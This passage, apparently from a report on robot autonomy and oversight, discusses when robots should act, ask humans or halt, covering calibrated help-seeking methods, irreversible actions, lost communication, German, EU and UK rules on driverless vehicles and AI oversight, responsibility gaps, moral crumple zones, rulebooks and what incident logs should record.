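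A robot should probably treat "stop" differently from other orders, since halting is usually easier to reverse than acting. A hospital can wire a robot's stop button directly to its brakes, but the robot should check an order to enter an isolation corridor before obeying it. Stopping can still do harm, as it did when a robotaxi blocked an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises Carey and Everitt's strict standard for robots that accept shutdown, which includes the condition that shutting down is never harmful.

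### Calibrated rules for asking

All these arguments depend on a realistic estimate of how likely the robot is to be right. A language model that plans for a robot can assign a probability to each option, but these probabilities may not match how often it is correct. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that corrects for this with a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

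Take the order "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a confidence to each of the five.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence exceeds a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

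The threshold comes from a calibration set of, for example, 400 situations for which people have marked the right answer. For each one, the program records a score equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. To limit errors to 15%, it uses the 341st smallest score as the threshold. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with confidence of at least 0.2. An overconfident model produces high scores in calibration, so its threshold is more lenient and the robot asks more often. The paper tightens the error limit slightly in case the calibration set is unrepresentative.

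KnowNo's guarantee holds if new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration set and the person always answers correctly. It covers the choice of plan but not its execution. In an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

KnowNo's 85% target limits the share of wrong choices across many situations, whereas the 0.85 threshold for the lift depends on how much harm one particular mistake would do. Under KnowNo's 15% error limit, putting an apple in the wrong bin counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, mentions a later method by Lidard and colleagues that accounts for the risk of the uncertain action.

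*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and has a vision-language model compare descriptions of the outcomes with the instruction. The model can also answer "none of the above". If one outcome is left after calibration, the robot acts. If several are left, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take over and learns from the demonstration. This last case is the closest to an infeasible mission, because the robot has concluded that none of its options will satisfy the request.

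On a task with a cup and two bins, an earlier method without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but by only 15 for ambiguous ones. Adding calibration and questions raised it by another 15 points in the ambiguous cases. People had to intervene in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the controller triggered the request. These figures count a question as a single step, which is more appropriate when the person is already standing beside the robot than when they have to be called away from a patient.

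*ENCP* (2026) shows how the benefit of asking shrinks as a robot asks more often. A simulated robot follows written directions through a building. When too many next moves seem plausible, it asks for help, and the simulator gives it the correct move. The table compares these results with KnowNo's.

| Test | Success without help | Success with help | How often the robot asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, sorting toy food | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
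| Ren and colleagues, office kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| *ENCP*, asks if more than 15 moves are plausible | 71.2% | 76.9% | 6.4% |
| *ENCP*, asks if more than 8 moves are plausible | 71.2% | 91.1% | 32.3% |
| *ENCP*, asks if more than one move is plausible | 71.2% | 98.8% | 68.7% |

Between the first and second *ENCP* settings, each percentage point increase in how often the robot asks for help raises the success rate by about 0.55 points. Between the second and third, the gain falls to about 0.21 points. A hospital could choose the setting beyond which the added success no longer justifies the extra questions. All five success rates assume a helper who never makes mistakes, so they would probably be lower with real operators.

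Calibration can also miss its target. In the same paper, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target kept the right move in only about 85% of cases. The proposed correction raised this to 96.5%, but it also raised the average number of moves kept from 2.6 to 6.7, so a robot that asks a person whenever several moves are left would ask more often.

### When the robot's confidence is wrong

Suppose the hospital robot estimates a 90% chance that operators would endorse its plan, but they endorse such plans only 70% of the time. The robot takes the lift, expecting a value of 7. The true average is 1, and asking a faultless operator would have been worth 4. The robot cannot find this error by repeating the calculation, because it would use the same wrong probability.

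Pathak and Krishna found far larger errors than this. They gave six open vision-language models images of a failed task and asked for the cause. For failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL's stated confidence was always 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2's was always 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". Qwen2.5-VL gave that answer for every failed grasp when it was the last option in the list, but for only 3% to 6% of them when it was the first, so these refusals were not a sign of caution either.

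The models also did not adjust to the penalty for asking a question. For the two models analysed most closely, the best policy was to ask when the penalty was 1 or 3 and to act when it was 6 or 10. Qwen asked every time at every penalty level. Llama 3.2 asked in 19% to 29% of cases, including when the penalty was low and its diagnoses were poor. The paper recommends basing the decision on accuracy measured in earlier trials and on stated penalties, and disregarding the model's reported confidence. The tests were run in simulation, with about 35 episodes for each type of failure, and they used small models, so larger ones may do better.

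Asking still helped. Four models that did no better alone than always making the same guess reached 70% to 81% accuracy after one answer, close to the simulated person's own 80%. But that person used the same words as the list of possible causes. When the answers used everyday language to describe what had happened, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano. The 10% error rate in the lift calculation therefore has to include correct answers that the robot misunderstands.

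Sometimes the robot can find the answer without a person. Image classifiers identified the cause of a failed grasp at most 55% of the time, while a classifier using the arm's force sensors was right 99% of the time. Four of the six language models also did better than always guessing the same cause when given the force readings as ten lines of text. The off-switch game leaves out such alternatives because the person is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. Before interrupting a nurse, the hospital robot could check whether the resuscitation team has reserved the lift.

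### Acts that cannot be undone

Suppose that a wrong trip through the isolation corridor carries a penalty of 200 instead of 20, because the spread of an infection can't be reversed, and that the hospital has left the decision to the operator. If the operator never makes mistakes, the robot should ask her unless it is more than 98.5% sure she would endorse the trip.

If the operator errs 10% of the time, asking is worth $29p-23$, which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.79. Even at $p=0.7$, the robot should drop the plan without asking, because the risk that she approves it by mistake outweighs the benefit. When the harm is large and permanent, one person's approval is not enough protection. Requiring approval from a second person who errs independently would reduce mistaken approvals from 10% to 1%. Alternatively, the hospital can keep the ban as a hard constraint, which leaves no decision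 to make during the mission.

Reversibility is a useful criterion because the robot can often judge it without knowing what the operator wants. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) calls a state live if the robot can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a dead end if it cannot. A Mars rover in safe mode is in a live state as long as it can charge its battery and receive instructions. The planner Zilberstein proposes gives priority to staying in live states and only then minimises the cost of reaching the goal. He calls a system "strong" if it stays safe even when people answer late or make mistakes.

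The mission formula is a poor guide to which acts can be undone. Once a robot breaks an "always" rule, nothing it does later can make the formula true again, whether it has carried an infection out of the corridor or left a wheel mark on a wet floor. A missed deadline also makes the formula permanently false, although medicine that arrives at 10:12 may do almost as much good as it would have at 10:00. People have to specify which violations do lasting harm, just as they specify which constraints are hard.

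While it waits, a robot can also take steps that it can undo. If the hospital robot drives to the lift while the nurse reads its message, it saves time if the nurse says yes and only has to drive back otherwise. If this reduces the penalty for waiting from 3 to 1, asking a faultless operator is the better choice up to $p=0.95$.

*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) describes an uncrewed ship with urgent orders to return to base. Twenty nautical miles from port, it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere behind it. It has enough fuel to go back ten miles and still reach port. For those ten miles it can still either look for the sailor or return to base, so it can turn round at once and ask for instructions on the way. Assuming a speed of 20 knots, the operator has half an hour to answer.

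The operator's answer may become outdated during that time. In the paper's simulations, a policy that weighed the rescue against returning home sometimes abandoned a sailor the ship had spotted. Jones and colleagues point out that people see rescue as a duty once they have found the person. A policy that never abandoned a spotted sailor performed almost as well overall. An operator who told the ship to turn for home before the sighting would probably decide differently afterwards, so the ship should ask again.

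### Deadlines and lost communication

The lift calculation assumes that an answer always comes in time. If it comes in time only with probability $a$, and the robot otherwise has to give up the plan, asking a faultless operator is worth $10ap-3$. When 60% of answers arrive in time, the robot should ask if $p$ is between 0.5 and about 0.71, a much narrower range than before. When fewer than 45% arrive in time, asking is never the best choice.

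A short deadline also makes the answers worse. Zilberstein cites driving research in which people who did not scan a curve five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. A person who has been doing something else needs time to understand the situation. If a robot asks with two seconds left, it will mostly get guesses. The robot should ask as soon as it expects it may need an answer, even if the question turns out to be unnecessary.

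*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids the wait by letting the robot continue while a person watches. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot arm's planned path in the room and takes control if the path looks wrong. After training on five such sessions per task, one type of controller succeeded in 70.3% of trials, compared with 44.0% for a controller trained on corrections that people made without the preview. These figures measure what the robots learned, not how many errors the operators prevented. At the system's settings, the preview covers only the next 1.5 seconds, so it works for someone who is already watching but not for an operator supervising a fleet.

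When communication fails completely, the robot can only choose between taking the lift, worth $30p-20$, and dropping the plan, worth 0, so it should take the lift if $p$ is above two thirds. This applies only to requirements that people have allowed the robot to relax, so it still may not cross the isolation corridor when its radio is broken. It is safer if the staff decide before the mission what the robot should do when it gets no answer, because the robot then does not have to rely on its own estimate of $p$.

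A robot that proceeds unless someone objects also has to distinguish a lost connection from a busy operator, because an operator whose screen has frozen cannot object. It should keep confirming that the operator is receiving its messages and fall back on the agreed response if the confirmations stop.

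## Who answers for a relaxed rule or a stopped robot

When staff decide in advance what a robot should do if nobody replies, they make part of a decision that the robot will carry out later. If a patient is then harmed, people who ask who is responsible may mean any of four things. Someone is causally responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the harm. They are to blame if they deserve criticism, which normally requires that they could have known better and acted differently. They are legally liable if they must pay compensation or a fine, which the law can require even of someone who did nothing wrong. They have a duty to explain if they owe the injured person or the authorities an account of what happened.

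Suppose the hospital robot takes the isolation corridor because that route has a total penalty of 10 and the lift route has 11, and a patient catches an infection. The robot is one cause, but nobody can collect compensation from it, and blaming it would achieve nothing. The engineers who set the penalties, the manufacturer whose planner accepted them and the managers who put the robot into service also contributed. Who is to blame and who must explain what happened depend on which decision was wrong.

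| What led to the harm | Who may deserve blame | Who can best explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's bounds left the corridor open | The designer, if a test mission would have revealed the gap | The designer, from the specification |
| The hospital's penalties favoured the corridor | Whoever set them, if they could have added up the totals | The hospital, from the planner's calculation |
| The robot chose from a list that people had approved | Perhaps nobody, if the list was reasonable | Whoever keeps the robot's records |
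| The operator approved the corridor | The operator, if she had the facts and enough time; otherwise whoever designed the request | The operator, with a copy of what she saw |
| The robot stood still and the medicine came too late | Whoever made halting the default or left too few people to answer | The organisation that runs the robots |

Several rows can apply at once. For example, an operator may approve a bad route that reached her screen only because of the penalties, and the designer may not have warned the hospital that small penalties add up.

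Harm from a robot standing still is the easiest to overlook. An infection can be traced to a robot's trip through a particular corridor, but if a patient gets worse because her medicine is late, the robot may have obeyed every prohibition, and the hospital can describe the delay as caution. A company that expects blame for a bad manoeuvre but none for a long wait has a reason to make its robots halt too often.

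### Germany's law on driverless vehicles

Germany has put the choice between halting and continuing into a statute. Its autonomous driving law took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany*, and allows driverless vehicles on public roads in approved areas. Most of the law's wording comes from the government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Parliament changed several provisions before passing it, and the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) lists those changes.

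The law requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't steer the vehicle or have to watch it constantly. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the approach as "no driver" and "no remote driving".

Take a driverless delivery van that comes up behind a broken-down lorry on a street with a solid centre line. The law provides for these steps:

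1. The van recognises that it could continue only by breaking traffic law, so it puts itself into a minimal risk state, the German law's term for a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes manoeuvres for continuing, such as passing the lorry on the other side of the line, and sends the supervisor data with which to judge the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. She releases the manoeuvre if the data allow her to judge it and it would not endanger traffic safety.
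4. The van carries out the manoeuvre itself. If the radio link breaks, it must enter a minimal risk state without waiting for an instruction.

The supervisor can also prescribe a manoeuvre when the van cannot handle a situation alone. The van must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, enter a minimal risk state instead of carrying it out.

In the terms used for the hospital robot, a traffic rule is a hard constraint that a person may relax for the vehicle, but the supervisor must also obey the ban on endangering people. The statute does not explicitly allow a released manoeuvre to break a traffic rule. However, the vehicle proposes manoeuvres only when every way of continuing would break one, so the procedure would have little purpose if the supervisor could never allow a violation.

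The vehicle can refuse a manoeuvre based on what it perceives, but it has no similar power to reject factual claims from a supervisor. If a supervisor wrongly told it that a school bus had no active signals, as the remote agent did in Austin, the vehicle might detect no danger in driving on.

#### What parliament changed

Under the bill, the supervisor had to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and she had enough data to assess it. Read literally, this obliged her to approve the manoeuvre even if her assessment was unfavourable. The enacted version requires her to assess the manoeuvre and allows release only if it is safe. This makes her approval a stronger safeguard, but also makes her easier to blame when she gets it wrong.

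Parliament also rewrote the definition of the minimal risk state. The bill defined it as a state that gives other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. The enacted text adds the vehicle's occupants and specifies that the vehicle stops in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on, with due regard to the traffic situation. This partly meets Smith's call for a minimum standard of safety, although "safest possible" still permits stopping in a poor place if every other place is worse.

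A later amendment let vehicles with EU type approval operate under the law. Neither the bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026) nor the changes in the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) altered the steps above.

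#### After the vehicle has stopped

A separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), regulates how a halt ends. Before ending a minimal risk state, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. If a defect caused the stop, someone has to drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. The ordinance allows manual control from outside the vehicle only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away, so a supervisor in another city would have to send someone.

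This procedure makes each stop explainable, but it takes time. If all 1,593 Waymo stops during the San Francisco blackout had counted as minimal risk states, and each investigation had taken two minutes, supervisors would have spent a total of 53 hours on them. The ordinance therefore makes an exception for a vehicle whose minimal risk state endangers or obstructs traffic. The vehicle must leave the road at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data.

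The exception may be hard to carry out in a traffic jam. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, asks for a workable interpretation of the removal duty, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. The request is reasonable for a van on a quiet street but weaker for a large fleet, because one cause can stop dozens of vehicles together, which rarely happens with conventional breakdowns.

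#### Supervisor, keeper and manufacturer

The law divides the remaining duties among three parties. When a vehicle enters a minimal risk state, the supervisor must immediately contact any passengers and take the measures needed to protect traffic. The ordinance requires her to have a driving licence, training from the manufacturer, and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification. She may use assistants with at least three years' experience in the field, who must train every year and pass a practical test with simulated malfunctions.

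The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account. It must maintain the vehicle, carry out a test drive and an inspection every day before service, have the whole vehicle checked every 90 days, and provide the supervisor's rooms and computer systems. The enacted text requires the keeper to ensure that someone fulfils the supervisor's tasks, so a company can appoint a supervisor but remains responsible for whether the job gets done, including when there are too few people to do it. The bill would have made the keeper perform those tasks, and the Library of Congress still describes the keeper as acting as supervisor.

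The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, show that its electronics and radio link are secure, offer training, and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. If a van could not detect that its only way forward was unlawful, this declaration would be wrong, and the manufacturer would be at fault rather than the supervisor.

Under an older rule of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries and damage that arise from operating it, even if nobody was careless. The keeper must also insure the supervisor against liability. An injured cyclist can therefore claim compensation without proving whether the planner, the supervisor or the manufacturer made the mistake, and the companies and insurers can argue about that later. A patient whose ambulance waited behind a stopped van has a harder case, because she would have to show that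 the delay made her condition worse.

Bitkom writes that responsibility is moving from the driver to systems and operators. Liability is moving only to operators, since a system has no money and no legal duties. The law assigns each duty to a supervisor, a keeper or a manufacturer.

### European and British rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is broader. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

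Article 14 gives people the means to intervene but does not specify who may relax which rule. It also presupposes that the system can halt in a safe state, which an underwater vehicle beneath an ice shelf cannot. It affects cars only indirectly, because the Act leaves vehicles under EU type approval largely to their own legislation. The high-risk duties have also been postponed, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

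The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about autonomous behaviour. Its safety requirements cover control systems that have evolving behaviour or logic and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

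The limit on task and movement space resembles a bound. If the manufacturer excludes isolation areas from the hospital robot's movement space, no number of missed deliveries can justify entering one. But the manufacturer defines the space, and a careless definition could include the corridor. The regulation also uses "correction" more narrowly than the hospital example does. It concerns keeping the machine safe, so a nurse who postpones the linen is not making a correction in that sense.

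In their joint consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge forward through pedestrians. Human drivers sometimes relax the rules in all three ways, but each relaxation needs a different limit. A car might be allowed to mount an empty pavement to let an ambulance pass, or to exceed the speed limit by a set amount. Edging forward is harder to limit, because a car that never does it may stand still for as long as people keep walking in front of it, but doing it routinely puts pressure on people who have priority.

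The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general test instead of listing exceptions. A self-driving vehicle must travel safely and legally, and the Act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so an occasional infraction is compatible with the test. The authorised self-driving entity, a company, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the vehicle who could take over is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives itself.

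Under the German procedure, a supervisor decides whether to approve a particular manoeuvre, so an investigator can later ask her why she approved it. Under the British test, the company and the regulator settle an acceptable level of risk beforehand, which avoids a queue of requests but means that no individual approved a given infraction. A British investigator would have to ask the company whether the infraction was a rare failure it had anticipated or evidence of a bad design.

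### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for certain machines. The best-known argument comes from Matthias (2004), whose paper *The Responsibility Gap* claims that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, and holding them responsible would be unjust. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machines do.

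The argument doesn't apply well to a minimum-violation planner. Given the same map, mission and penalties, an exact planner will choose the same route each time, so someone at the hospital could have worked out beforehand that the corridor would score better than the lift. The engineers may not have foreseen this particular blockage, but they could have foreseen that some blockage would eventually make the planner compare the two routes' penalties.

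It fits the vision-language-action models better. When π0.5 carried out the original task despite self-contradictory instructions, nobody had written a rule telling it to. The manufacturer might not know which training examples produced this behaviour, or whether the next instruction would trigger it.

Even then, people can know that a machine may do harm without knowing exactly what it will do. A dog's owner can be blamed for letting a dog that bites run loose, even if she cannot predict which child it will bite. A company that sells a robot after reading such test results knows enough to restrict what the robot may do, or to keep it away from patients. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard argues that our existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with these cases. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Nyholm compares a robot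 to a junior partner in a collaboration that people start, supervise and can stop, which makes those people the natural ones to hold responsible.

These replies narrow the gap but do not close it in every case. Suppose a careful manufacturer has tested its robot, the hospital has followed the manual, and a rare combination of events still leads to an infection. The patient can receive compensation under strict liability, but perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same is true of many accidents that do not involve robots. It becomes troubling if companies arrange their systems so that each participant knows only a small part of what is happening and can truthfully claim not to have foreseen the result.

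### The moral crumple zone

The opposite problem is that a person receives too much blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people hold a human operator responsible for an automated system she had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the occupants. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

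One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but they had suddenly had to take over a task that automation normally did for them, and their instrument readings were contradictory. An account that begins with their mistakes leaves out how the system helped create the situation.

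A technical supervisor could end up in the same position. Her name is on the release, but other people choose the proposals, the camera angle and the number of vehicles she oversees. The German law offers some protection, since she may release a manoeuvre only if the data allow an assessment, so she should refuse when the image is blurred. But if each refusal leaves a vehicle standing in traffic and her employer tracks the delays, she will feel pressure to approve. Training alone does not remove this risk, as the Boeing pilots showed when they missed conflicts in what they approved.

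Experimental evidence suggests the concern is realistic. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020), participants read about crashes in cars whose control was shared between a person and a machine. They put more blame on whichever had erred when only one did, but when both had erred, they blamed the machine less than the person. The participants judged short written stories, so courts and investigators with full records may decide differently.

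The concept can also excuse too much. Some operators are careless, and one who approved the isolation corridor while reading her messages would deserve blame even if the display was poor. Elish's cases show how misplaced blame arises but don't measure how often it happens. To tell deserved blame from misplaced blame, an investigator has to know what the operator saw, how long she had and whether she could realistically have refused.

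### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a general standard with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

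Neither condition requires a person to approve each action as it happens. The hospital robot takes the lift without asking anyone, under the agreement that the head nurse accepted on Monday. The trip meets both conditions if the agreement reflects why the medicine matters and she understood what the robot might do under it. An operator who approves her fortieth request in an hour without reading it is more directly involved but has less control in this sense.

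The planner's handling of the isolation corridor fails the tracking condition. The hospital's ban is meant to prevent infection, but the planner traded it off against late linen because the ban was represented only by the number 10. A higher number would still not represent the hospital's reason. Keeping the corridor closed until a person has considered that reason would come closer to meeting the condition.

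The tracking condition is difficult to meet when people's reasons conflict. Ward staff want their linen, the infection-control team wants the corridor empty, and the manufacturer wants few interruptions. A robot cannot follow all of these reasons, and the theory does not by itself rank them or give regulators a way to measure whether tracking is good enough.

The tracing condition also has a practical weakness. A company can name a person who signed a document and attended the training but had no power to change the bounds. Even if she understands that others may blame her, that does not make the blame fair. A person who accepts a bound should meet the condition only if she could have refused it, which the hospital can check more easily than her state of mind.

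### Rulebooks and their authors

Priority orders may leave a clearer record of who decided what. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) describes a method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each of which scores how badly a possible outcome violates it. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranking rule.

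With a written ranking, an investigator can look up after an incident which rule ranked higher and who decided that. With weighted penalties, she would find three numbers and have to work out what they implied for the robot's route. A written ranking also lets people object before anyone is hurt. The infection-control team can understand "the corridor ban ranks above deliveries" without knowing any mathematics, but it can learn little from a penalty of 10.

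The ranking can leave some pairs of rules unordered. Suppose the hospital's rulebook contains the corridor ban and a rule to keep the lift free for the resuscitation team, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The corridor route and the lift route each break one of these rules, so neither is better under the rulebook. If the robot's software takes whichever plan comes first in a list, nobody has decided which rule to break, even though the rulebook appears to settle every conflict. A robot in this position should halt and ask, and the hospital should then rank the two rules.

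Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve the priorities already in it. A regulator could then rank the most important rules, a manufacturer could add further rules beneath them, and a hospital could settle the remaining ties, with each answering for its own layer. But the scores can make this division less clear. If a regulator ranks pedestrian safety first, but the manufacturer's score begins to rise only when a car passes within half a metre of a pedestrian, the manufacturer has decided much of what the rule means.

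So a rulebook moves responsibility to its authors. For the hospital robot that is mostly an improvement, because they can consult people and test their ranking in advance, which an operator with thirty seconds to decide cannot do. It is a poor result if the author is a junior engineer who copied the ranking from an older product and had no authority over infection control. Each entry should therefore give the reason for the priority, the person who accepted it, and a review date. The people most affected, such as patients or pedestrians, have usually had no say in the ranking, and a clear record does not by itself make it legitimate.

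### What a log must hold

The reliability of any account of a relaxed rule or a stopped robot depends on the data behind it. The German law requires the keeper to store the vehicle's position, speed and software version, its surroundings and the weather, the quality of the radio link, the number and times of released manoeuvres, and any commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. This duty applies when the supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near misses, when the vehicle swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, and when operation is disrupted.

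The statutory list does not mention manoeuvres that the vehicle proposed and the supervisor rejected, or the supervisor's reasons for releasing one. An annex to the ordinance sets the exact parameters. Judging by the statute and the main part of the ordinance, a halt results in a written investigation, whereas a released manoeuvre is recorded mainly as a time and a command. That record is not enough to explain why a vehicle crossed a solid line.

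To reconstruct either kind of event, an investigator needs the following:

| Record | For a relaxation | For a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and bounds | The version in force, and who accepted it | The same, including the rule that required the halt |
| The robot's model | Map, sensor data and assumptions, with times | The same, and why the stopping place counted as safe |
| Options | Each plan considered, the requirements it broke and its score | The same, including permitted plans that the robot did not use |
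| Human decision | The request as displayed, the answer and the time taken | Each request sent, the length of the queue and the number of people on duty |
| Outcome | The route taken and any further departures | How long the robot stood, whom it blocked and who ended the halt |

The request as displayed matters because a text summary can hide the problem. In the Austin case, judging the answer "No" requires both the wording of the prompt and the image on the agent's screen. For a halt, much of the evidence concerns things that did not happen, such as a reply that never came. Software that logs events only when the robot acts will miss them.

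For the hospital robot's trip in the lift, the log might record that the main corridor was blocked at 9:52, with the photo. It might also show that the planner considered the lift and the isolation corridor, and that the corridor ban ruled out the isolation corridor. The log would then include the arrival time, 10:12, and a reference to Monday's agreement, version 3, which allows the medicine to be up to 15 minutes late. A relative who asks why the medicine was late can then learn why and who accepted the delay.

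A log is less informative when the robot uses a learned model. The hospital can store the camera image, the model's version and its score of 0.8 for the kitchen entrance, and can usually reproduce the score with the same software and settings, but it still may not know why the score was 0.8. An explanation generated by the model is no substitute for knowing the reason, because it can be plausible and still have had no influence on the choice.

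People also need access to the log. Germany lets third parties demand the stored data from the vehicle's keeper if they need it for a legal claim and the vehicle was involved in an event that caused injury or property damage. That helps the cyclist more than the patient in the delayed ambulance, who may not know which van stood in the way. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make it possible to record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year, but only so that authorities can check that the machine conforms to the rules. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. A patient who learns of an error after two years could find that the data have been deleted.

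The hospital can test its log before relying on it. It can give the record of an ordinary trip to an engineer who was not involved and ask her to rerun the planner on the stored map, mission and bounds. If the planner returns a different route, or if she cannot tell who allowed the robot to be late, the record is missing something.
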